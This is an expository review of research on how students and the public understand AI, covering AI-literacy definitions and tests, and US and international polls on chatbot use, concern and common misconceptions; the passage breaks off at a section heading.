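# How students and the public understand artificial intelligence, and how lessons, media and explanations change their views

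## What counts as understanding AI, and how researchers measure it

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people know about AI systems, what they wrongly believe about them, and how they use, trust and judge them. Researchers in education, psychology, communication and human-computer interaction study it with polls, tests, interviews and experiments. The field is young and grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (Gu and Ericson, 2025), a review of publications on teaching AI in schools and universities, included 38 from 2023 and 48 from 2024, although its search ended in July 2024.

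The term "AI" has no fixed meaning. Gu and Ericson note that it referred to search algorithms in the 1950s, expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) in the 1980s, machine learning (programs that find patterns in data) in the 2000s and large language models in the 2020s. People asked about "AI" may be thinking of a film robot, a recommendation feed or a chatbot. Much recent research is about chatbots, and researchers need an account of how chatbots work to judge whether a belief about them is correct.

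### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and returns a probability for each word-piece, or token, that might come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how such a system is developed.

In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. After "The kettle is on the", the trained model assigns a higher probability to "stove" than to "sonnet". To write a reply, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token.

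After pretraining, a model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. To get it to answer, developers train it further on sample instructions with good responses, and on people's judgements of which replies are better. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model.

A company then builds a product around the model. The product puts standing instructions before the user's message, may store notes from earlier conversations, and may let the model use web search or other tools. The tools' results are added to the text the model uses to predict the next token. The model's weights don't change while people chat.

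"Just autocomplete" is a fair description of pretraining, but it leaves out the later training and the tools. Surveys find that people commonly believe a chatbot looks up its answers. This is true when a reply draws on a web search, but not when it comes from the model's weights alone.

### Knowledge, skill, trust and opinion

Researchers try to separate four things that pollsters and headline writers often merge: knowledge, skill, trust and opinion. Knowledge covers questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether a model's weights change during a conversation. Skill is the ability to do a task well, such as getting a usable summary of a lease and spotting that it leaves out the notice period. Trust is the expectation that a system's output will be good, while reliance is whether a person acts on that output in a given case. Opinion concerns AI's effects on society, such as whether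 it will destroy more jobs than it creates, and can't be scored as right or wrong.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of 24 publications on how to measure competence with AI, points out that one person may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly, while another checks claims carefully without much technical knowledge. Neither a high nor a low trust score is good in itself, because good judgement means trusting a system about as far as its performance warrants, and performance varies from task to task. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) noted that trust in consumer polls also depended heavily on the task. A single question about trusting "AI" therefore averages over tasks as different as translating a menu and reading an X-ray. A poll can also show that most respondents worry about AI without showing how many of them understand it.

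### Definitions of AI literacy

The goal of AI lessons is usually called AI literacy. Long and Magerko wrote the definition that later authors most often adopt: a set of competencies with which people can judge AI technologies critically, communicate and work with AI effectively, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. They drew on 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls, and sorted the competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it. The competencies include telling whether a product uses AI and deciding when a task suits AI and when it calls for human skills. They don't include programming, because Long and Magerko argued that most people who deal with AI in daily life will never need to program it and that having to code keeps many learners out.

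The definition is broad enough to cover lessons with little in common. Gu and Ericson sorted 124 publications by how the writers viewed AI and what they wanted AI literacy for. Some writers treated AI as technical detail (how a program learns from labelled examples), some as a tool (how to get good work out of ChatGPT), and some as a force in society (racial and gender bias in face recognition). Gu and Ericson classed the purposes as functional, such as preparing pupils for jobs that use AI, critical, such as preparing citizens to weigh in on regulation, or "indirectly beneficial", such as raising interest in science. Many publications combine several of these.

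After ChatGPT's release, more publications treated AI purely as a tool. Gu and Ericson found three in 2023 and nineteen, or 40 per cent of the year's total, in the part of 2024 they searched. Most of them were about university students. Comparatively few publications combined tool use with critical questions about the tools.

Some lessons aim to shape attitudes toward AI. In three related studies, kindergarten children, four years old on average, played with social robots. The researchers acknowledged that children of that age hardly understand AI, and aimed to give them a favourable view of it. "Improved AI literacy" can therefore mean that undergraduates write better prompts or that four-year-olds like robots more.

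Memarian and Doleck, in *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy*, found the same lack of agreement in 72 studies. One framework they list includes law and data security, while another runs from recognising AI to creating it. They propose treating AI literacy as an extension of digital literacy, which Long and Magerko had called a prerequisite for it. Several tests and questionnaires are based on a simpler scheme that Ng and colleagues published in 2021, with four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and ethics.

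### Self-ratings and tests

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. In a typical self-report item, respondents rate from one to five how far they agree with the sentence "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". This item comes from a questionnaire that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave to practising and trainee schoolteachers in Taiwan.

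An objective test has right answers. One question in *GLAT*, a 20-question test for university students (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), asks which statement best describes an LLM. The right answer is that it predicts the next word from the words before it. The wrong answers are that it summarises large volumes of web content, translates a text into several languages at once, or fills in ready-made templates. Such tests were rare until recently. Lintner's systematic review, which Verí takes as a baseline, found thirteen self-report scales and three objective tests as of mid-2024. Several more tests have appeared since.

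If self-ratings and tests measured the same thing, people who rate themselves highly would also score highly on tests. Researchers check this with the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

Zhang and colleagues gave 288 teachers both self-rating and test questions based on one framework. The twelve correlations between self-rated and tested components ranged from .07 to .24, so even the most closely related pair shared only about 6 per cent of their variation. Short scales are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but this only partly explains the weak agreement. The standard correction, based on the study's least reliable scales, would raise the highest correlation only to about .35.

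The link between self-ratings and test scores was even weaker among German-speaking adults. For *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) gave 514 people a long multiple-choice test, from which they kept 51 questions. Scores correlated at .58 with questions from two other objective tests and at .04 with a ten-item self-rating. The researchers had expected a weak link to self-ratings and took it as a sign that the test measures something other than confidence. A bad test could also produce a correlation near zero, but their inference holds up because scores correlated with the other tests.

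Verí pooled three studies that correlated overall self-ratings with overall test scores and found r = .055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.047 to .156, which includes zero. The estimate is less reliable than its 2,765 participants suggest, because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale. The largest study carries 77 per cent of the weight, and its published correlation is inconsistent with its published p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if no relation existed). Studies of small classes add little evidence. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) contains a correlation of −.39 between students' self-ratings and their scores on a five-question test, but the figures imply about a dozen students, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong in roughly one in five classes of that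 size.

When self-ratings and scores agree only weakly, some people may be underrating themselves while others overrate themselves. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the teachers in their study statistically, 43 fell into a group with high self-ratings and lower scores, and 59 into a group with low self-ratings and near-average scores. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a sample like this can look well calibrated on average even though many of its members misjudge themselves.

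Tests have so far predicted what people can do better than self-reports have, though the evidence is thin. Jin and colleagues had 83 students work on chart-reading tasks with a chatbot. Test scores predicted how well the students did, after controlling for their skill with charts and their baseline performance, but self-rated ChatGPT proficiency did not. Self-reports are still the right way to measure confidence, and they may also work for habits. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about checking and reflecting on AI output. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task.

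Objective tests also have faults, one of which is that their correct answers can go out of date. One GLAT question asks whether an LLM is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately in real time. Jin and colleagues, who expected the test to need updates, wrote it to test awareness that a model's training data stop at some date, but a respondent whose chatbot searches the web has good reason to disagree with the premise. Another question asks whether "we" should restrict what generative AI may produce, and offers two reasons for yes and two for no. Marking any of these answers correct treats an opinion as knowledge. Zhang and colleagues object that GLAT's technical vocabulary may lead teachers who can use AI in class to answer incorrectly. Markus and colleagues concede that knowledge often correlates only weakly with behaviour, so a high score doesn't guarantee sensible use.

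### What each kind of study can show

Each common research design provides evidence about a different part of a claim such as "learning how chatbots work makes people more cautious about the answers they get."

Pollsters ask many people the same questions. If the sample represents the population, the answers estimate how many people would call themselves cautious, at that time and with that wording. The answers do not measure how people behave, and any self-rating in a poll has the weakness just described. An interviewer can ask why, follow up an odd reply and find a belief that no questionnaire writer had thought of, but twenty interviews cannot establish how common the belief is. In a content analysis, researchers code texts by fixed rules and count, for instance, how many news articles describe chatbots as thinking. The counts describe what readers could have read but do not show how they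 interpreted it.

In a correlational study, researchers measure knowledge and caution in the same people and calculate how strongly the two are related. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but cautious people may also read up on the subject, or long schooling may raise both. The Taiwanese data are also open to more than one explanation. Among the 186 teachers who had already learned about AI literacy, the largest group, 75 people, rated themselves slightly above average but scored around average or below. There was no such group among the 102 teachers without that experience. Courses may inflate confidence, or confident people may be more likely to take one. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a more favourable interpretation, that prior learning goes with fewer extreme misjudgements. Because nobody assigned the teachers to courses, the study cannot establish which explanation is right.

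Before-and-after studies test the same people at the start and end of a lesson. Gu and Ericson describe a workshop after which 31 middle-school pupils knew more about machine learning and had more ethical concerns about it. Such a result shows that pupils changed, but the lesson may not be the cause. Pupils may remember the questions from the first test, or give the answers they think the teacher wants. During a longer course, they may also learn about AI from the news. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by giving both tests to a similar group that doesn't take the lesson.

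In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to receive a lesson or not. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the lesson. Random assignment differs from random sampling, which concerns how researchers recruit participants. An experiment with volunteers from one university can show that a lesson worked on them, but not that it would work on pensioners. Similarly, measuring attitudes minutes after a message doesn't show whether any change lasts into the following month.

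### Effect size

Because studies use different tests, researchers convert their results into a common unit. Take an invented experiment in which chance assigns 200 pupils either to a lesson on chatbots or to no lesson. On a 20-question test afterwards, the pupils who had the lesson average 13 right answers and the others 11. In both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 4. The effect size d is the difference divided by the spread:

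d = (13 − 11) / 4 = 0.5

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means about 69 per cent of the pupils who had the lesson scored higher than the average pupil who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the lesson had no effect. The related measure g corrects for small samples.

Effect size is separate from statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of participants. Verí calculates that a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people would pass the usual threshold for significance, although it accounts for only 0.25% of the variation. Effect size also depends on the test, since questions that reuse a lesson's own examples will tend to yield a larger d than questions about new cases.

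The measured effect also depends on the study's design. Suppose both groups of the 200 invented pupils had averaged 10 on the same test beforehand, and the group without the lesson rose to 11 just from taking it twice. A researcher who followed only the pupils in the lesson would see a rise from 10 to 13 and, dividing by the same spread, report a d of 0.75, although the lesson accounts for only 0.5 of that.

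## What opinion polls show about awareness, use and expectations

Nearly all American adults have heard of AI, about half use chatbots, and more expect harm from AI than benefit. The most detailed recent figures come from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is based on Pew's survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026.

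Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses and interviews by phone the members who don't take surveys online. For this survey, 87 per cent of the members it approached answered, but the response rate was only 3 per cent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, internet use and other traits. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, meaning that about 95 in 100 samples would give a result within that distance of the true figure. The margin covers only chance differences between samples, and the wording of a question can shift a result by ten times as much.

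### Awareness and first associations

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, 26 per cent of US adults told Pew they had heard or read "a lot" about AI. The share was 33 per cent in 2023, 40 in 2024, 47 in 2025 and 48 in February 2026, when only 3 per cent had heard nothing at all. Before 2026, the question began with a short definition of AI that gave recognising speech and pictures as examples. Dropping the definition can't explain the trend, because 21 of the 22 points of growth came earlier.

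Pew also asked respondents, for the first time, which type of AI came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent. Another 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, 7 per cent images and videos, and 6 per cent generative AI or large language models. Chatbots and language models together made up only about a third of the answers. Fewer than half a per cent of respondents named driverless cars.

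Some pollsters deal with this variety by describing AI before they ask about it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. The researchers gave respondents a paragraph with examples such as self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and music recommendations. They also told respondents that some AI can work without human supervision and replace people in many tasks. The description gives everyone the same starting point, but it introduces examples that hardly anyone in Pew's survey thought of first, and it mentions replacement before the questions about risk.

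### How many people use AI

When Pew asked adults whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 49 per cent said yes. About a quarter of adults used one daily. The most common purpose was searching for information (42 per cent of all adults), and 38 per cent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. One adult in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Among non-users, major reasons for not using chatbots included lack of interest (60 per cent), worries about personal data (54 per cent), distrust of the information (45 per cent) and not knowing how to use them (29 per cent). Lessons in operating a chatbot would therefore not address the more common objections.

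Use was well above 49 per cent in three other 2026 polls. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 US citizens, 67 per cent reported using AI at least a few times in the past month. In Rainie and Anderson's (2026) *Human Purpose in Peril*, a poll of 1,505 adults for Elon University, 65 per cent had used a large language model in the past week. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults, 72 per cent had used at least one major AI tool.

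The gap between Pew and Annenberg probably comes from the wording of their questions. Annenberg asked about "AI", while Pew asked about chatbots, and people can encounter AI without opening a chatbot. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 11 points more than said they used a chatbot. Growth in use during the year can't explain the gap, because the two surveys overlapped in time. The same company, SSRS, also collected the answers for both. Annenberg set a stricter standard for how often people used AI, since someone who uses a chatbot twice a year could say yes to Pew's "ever", so that difference doesn't explain the gap either.

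The Elon result is harder to explain, because anyone who used a language model in the past week should also say yes to "ever". The two polls found similar shares for ChatGPT, 43 per cent in Elon's and 44 in Pew's, and the shares for Copilot, Meta AI, Claude and Grok differed by at most three points. But the share for Gemini, Google's model, was 38 per cent in Elon's poll and 24 in Pew's. Google puts Gemini into its search engine and phones, so some of Elon's respondents may have counted a search summary as using Gemini. Three months of growth and differences between the samples may also have contributed.

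Rutgers asked whether people had ever used a tool, so its users include people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up. Its sample came from an online survey company that filled quotas for age, sex, race and region rather than choosing people at random. People who are seldom online are hard to reach this way and are probably less likely to use AI. The researchers weighted their data by internet use, which partly corrects for this.

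The wording of a question about AI use affects older people's answers most. In a March poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over had used AI, more than twice the 23 per cent in that age group who told Pew they use chatbots. For adults under 30 the figures were much closer, at 73 and 66 per cent. Young people who have used any AI have usually used a chatbot. Many older people who say they have used AI seem to be thinking of a search summary, a voice assistant or a single try, although YouGov's panel, which people sign up to join, may also contain unusually experienced internet users.

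Pew changed its question between 2024 and 2026, so its two figures are not directly comparable. In August 2024 it asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard of chatbots, and counted everyone else as a non-user. That gave 33 per cent. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one, and the figure was 49 per cent. People who tried a chatbot once and stopped can say yes to the old question and no to the new one, which would make the measured rise too small. Asking everyone could make it too large, because some people who say they have heard nothing about chatbots may recognise one by name. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but use clearly rose. Elon's figure went from 52 to 65 per cent between early 2025 and May 2026, and the Rutgers figure from 50 to 72 per cent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026.

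### What people expect AI to do

Pew asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Sixteen per cent expected a positive impact, 40 per cent a negative one and 31 per cent equal parts of both, while 13 per cent were not sure. People were somewhat less pessimistic about AI's impact on them personally, with 23 per cent expecting it to be positive and 31 per cent negative. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

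Annenberg's results are almost identical to Pew's, with 17 per cent positive, 42 negative and 32 equally both, although its question concerned the United States over 10 years rather than society over 20. Both pollsters offered the answer "equally positive and negative", and results look very different when people have to take a side. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 37 per cent of voters called AI a good thing for society, more than twice Pew's share of optimists. The Fox question also concerned present-day AI, which people may like more than the AI they expect in the future. Rainie and Anderson asked respondents to choose between two opposing statements. AI undermines people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks according to the first, which 64 per cent chose, and frees people to find greater purpose according to the second, which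 36 per cent chose. Because there was no middle option, the 64 per cent includes people who leaned only slightly that way.

People consistently see more danger for others than for themselves. Eom and colleagues asked people to rate the risk of AI on a five-point scale, and 48.6 per cent chose one of the top two points for society but only 24.1 per cent did for themselves. Expected benefits hardly differed, at 25.5 per cent for society and 25.3 per cent for oneself. In Elon's poll, similarly, most adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, yet 42 per cent of language-model users said that using AI had improved their critical thinking and 8 per cent said it had made it worse. These views can be consistent, since a person can expect AI to damage elections or other people's jobs while finding it useful for writing letters. The critical-thinking figures are self-ratings, not test results.

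Views on jobs follow the same pattern, with fewer people worried about their own work than about jobs in their household or the country as a whole. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53 per cent feared that they or someone they live with could lose work to AI. In Annenberg's survey, 41 per cent of employed people worried about losing their own job or hours. The survey questions also differ in other ways, so the sizes of the gaps between these figures mean little.

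Opinion also varies with the task. In Annenberg's survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, 19 per cent on the economy and 5 per cent on relations between the United States and China. But *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. Views also depend on how much control AI is given. In the Rutgers survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without supervision.

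### Concern since 2021

Our World in Data says that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. In the best-known American series, Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer and breaks down the "more concerned" share by age.

| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
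|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months when the public could use ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's (2026) question lists show that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a definition. The wording did not change between the later surveys, so it can't account for the jump.

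Since 2023 the total has stayed within two points, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest adults were the least concerned group in 2021, but by 2026 they were more concerned than every group except people over 65. Part of this rise may come from new adults who were wary from the start, rather than from people changing their minds, because roughly two in five of the adults under 30 in 2026 were minors in 2021.

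Other surveys also found young people becoming more negative about AI. Gallup reported that American attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. Gallup had recorded improvement over the previous two years, while Pew's overall figure barely changed. The results differ possibly because Gallup's survey with Bentley University covers several other matters, including how businesses use AI. Pew's health survey found that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients.

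The answer "more concerned than excited" shows which feeling is stronger but reveals little about how strong either one is. The 52 per cent who chose it in Pew's survey can include both people who are mildly uneasy and not at all excited and people who are extremely worried. When YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical".

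### Differences by age, sex and party

In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots and most likely to expect a negative effect on society. Sixty-six per cent used chatbots and 48 per cent expected a negative effect, compared with 23 and 35 per cent of people over 65. The gap in outlook is partly because older people more often said they were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure, 52 per cent of the youngest group and 44 per cent of the oldest expected harm. Chatbot use was only slightly lower among people aged 30 to 49, at 61 per cent.

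Groups that use chatbots at the same rate can have opposite expectations of AI, so use alone does not explain pessimism. Sixty-six per cent of upper-income adults used chatbots, the same share as among adults under 30. Yet 34 per cent of upper-income adults expected AI to be good for them personally and 24 per cent expected it to be bad, compared with 20 and 37 per cent of the under-30s. Asian Americans had the highest rate of use, 70 per cent, and were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected personal benefit than harm. Expectations may depend more on what AI might do to a person's prospects than on how often the person uses it. The share of young adults who expected job losses rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years, and in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the youngest generation of adults was the most pessimistic about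 jobs. Eom and colleagues also found that people aged 18 to 25 perceived the highest risk to society.

Some of these patterns also appear in a Pew survey of American teenagers published in February 2026. Searching for information was one of their main uses of chatbots, and some mentioned job losses when they described AI's effects in their own words. Girls viewed AI more negatively than boys did.

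Adult men and women now use chatbots at about the same rate (50 and 47 per cent), after an 11-point gap two years earlier. But men were more likely than women to expect AI to be good for society (22 and 11 per cent) and less likely to think it was advancing too quickly (58 and 68 per cent).

Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in their use of AI and differed only modestly in their expectations, with 43 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans expecting it to harm society. Republicans had been less trusting than Democrats, but are now more trusting. Between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans and fell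 from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats, while the national figure hardly moved. A Republican administration took office between the surveys, so some respondents were probably judging the people in charge of AI policy as much as AI itself. The parties remain closer on what to do about AI, with 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans in favour of strict regulation.

### The United States and other countries

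Americans are more worried about AI than people in much of the world. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, the polling company Ipsos found that most Americans were pessimistic about AI's effect on online disinformation and the job market, more so than people in most of the other countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive. Most of the detailed polling is American, so the levels of concern it finds are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Comparisons between countries also depend on translation and on who answers online surveys in each place.

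### Did the resignations of September 2026 change opinion?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Days later Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said there was a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. The story received wide coverage, and several pollsters were conducting surveys soon afterwards.

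Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Thirty-nine per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. A change between two polls includes the error of both, so if the August poll was about as large, the margin for the change is about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and the three-point rise could easily be chance.

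*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Quinnipiac University Poll, came out ten days later and repeated a question from March. Fifty-three per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters called "little changed". On the questions that pollsters repeated, then, the resignation and the warnings had at most a small immediate effect on the general view of AI. Later surveys could still find a slower change, though their publication dates may not show when people answered. Yam and colleagues, for example, published their report on 29 October, but their respondents had answered in June.

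Fear of extinction may have changed more, but the available figures are hard to compare. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from the week after the resignation, is ten points higher, but people can fear that something could happen without thinking it likely. The share who believed AI could threaten civilisation was already 61 per cent three years earlier, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

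In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Questions about concern produce high numbers partly because people can read them in two ways. Some respondents report how worried they are, given how unlikely they think extinction is, while others report how bad extinction would be. A much smaller share, 27 per cent, called human extinction from AI likely in a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, which Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

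The clearest shift in concern about extinction is between political camps. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise among liberals could have come at any time in those three years, so it can't be firmly linked to September.

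Support for slowing AI development was broad after the resignation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slower development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans favoured slowing development without stopping it. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these results can't show that the news created the support.

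### What respondents know about the thing they judge

People can agree that AI may end humanity without treating it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and nearly everyone who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher. These respondents may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or they may never have thought about the question until a pollster asked.

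Someone who expects harm from AI after reading about automated hiring and someone who is picturing the Terminator give a pollster the same answer, and self-ratings of understanding don't distinguish between them. In the Rutgers survey, 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average respondents correctly judged only 48 per cent of twelve statements about AI. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49 per cent.

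## What adults get right and wrong in questions about how AI works

Most American adults know what a chatbot does, but fewer than a third can pick out the usual description of how it produces an answer. The most useful evidence is an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. Their analysis was about attitudes, but the full data they released included four multiple-choice questions on how AI works. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the responses to those questions. The table shows the percentage of adults who chose each answer.

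| Question | Best answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86 | Mainly play video games: 5; control robots: 5; manage spreadsheets: 4 |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39 | Programmers wrote rules for writing: 33; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23 |
| What is AI doing when it answers? | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned: 28 | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45; following a script of prewritten responses: 21; a human writes each answer: 6 |
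| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up: 51 | The AI creates images in its mind: 21; too many questions overwhelm it: 18 |

Mishra leaves out one answer option for each of the questions about learning and hallucination. About 5 per cent of respondents must have chosen the missing option on learning, and about 10 per cent the one on hallucination.

Guessing can't explain why the database answer was so popular. People who guess at random choose each option about equally often, and only 6 per cent chose the human writer, so guessing accounts for at most about 6 percentage points of any answer's share. At least 39 per cent therefore found the database more plausible than the other options, and perhaps as few as 22 per cent really preferred word prediction.

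Regular users of AI answered this question almost the same way as adults in general, with 27 per cent choosing word prediction and 44 per cent the database. Frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about learning to write. The youngest adults were the most likely to get that one right, while older people tended to think that programmers had written rules. Using a chatbot shows people what it can do, but not how it produces its replies. Daily users in the Rutgers survey likewise scored only one point above the average on its twelve statements about AI.

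Non-users did slightly better than users on the meaning of "hallucination", by 52 to 49 per cent, but that gap is within the margin of error. The survey's margin was 3.2 points for the whole sample and is more than six for a comparison between two parts of it.

### Knowing the word and knowing the fact

The hallucination question tested whether people knew what the word means when applied to AI. Someone who has never heard "hallucination" used about software may still know that chatbots get things wrong, so the result doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

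More adults agree that AI can be wrong than say they understand the term "hallucinating". In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of adults said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. Yet 74 per cent agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and only 5 per cent disagreed. Two-thirds agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 53 per cent said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

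People were less sure about when AI makes things up. Eighteen per cent agreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth out of it, 51 per cent disagreed and 31 per cent chose neither. Fifteen per cent thought AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way, and 49 per cent rejected this. More people (68 per cent) rejected the statement that AI will never make things up if it is connected to the internet, and 9 per cent agreed with it.

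The wording of such statements affects the scores. Some respondents agree with almost anything, which raises the score when the right answer is "agree" and lowers it when the right answer is "disagree". Experienced test-takers also take words like "always" and "never" as a sign that a statement is probably false. The 74 and 68 per cent figures may therefore both be a little too high. Still, hardly anyone in the survey thought that AI was always right. The more common gap in knowledge was whether careful prompting removes the problem, and many of the people who chose the middle option probably didn't know.

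People also think of some kinds of failure much more readily than others. In August 2025, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues gave each of 960 American participants one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot, Waso (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. About half of the participants read only what the user wanted and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, in this case a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts, and rated how likely that was.

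Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with developers' decisions, such as what data to collect and how to use it. In a scenario about data collection, a bored user asks for the addresses of fun places nearby, and the chatbot, Waso, replies with an address and a real person's name, email address and phone number.

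An open question about what could go wrong measures what comes to mind, which is not quite the same as what people know. A participant may have read a lot about how AI companies gather personal data and still not think of it while imagining a day out. Also, only about 40 people answered the open question for each of the twelve types of failure, because each of the 24 scenarios had two versions and about 20 people saw each version.

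The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Eighty-five per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of all adults in Pew's most recent survey at the time. The wider public could be less aware of problems with data, or more aware, since over half of the people who didn't use chatbots in Pew's 2026 survey gave worries about personal data as a major reason.

### Does the database belief lead to misplaced trust?

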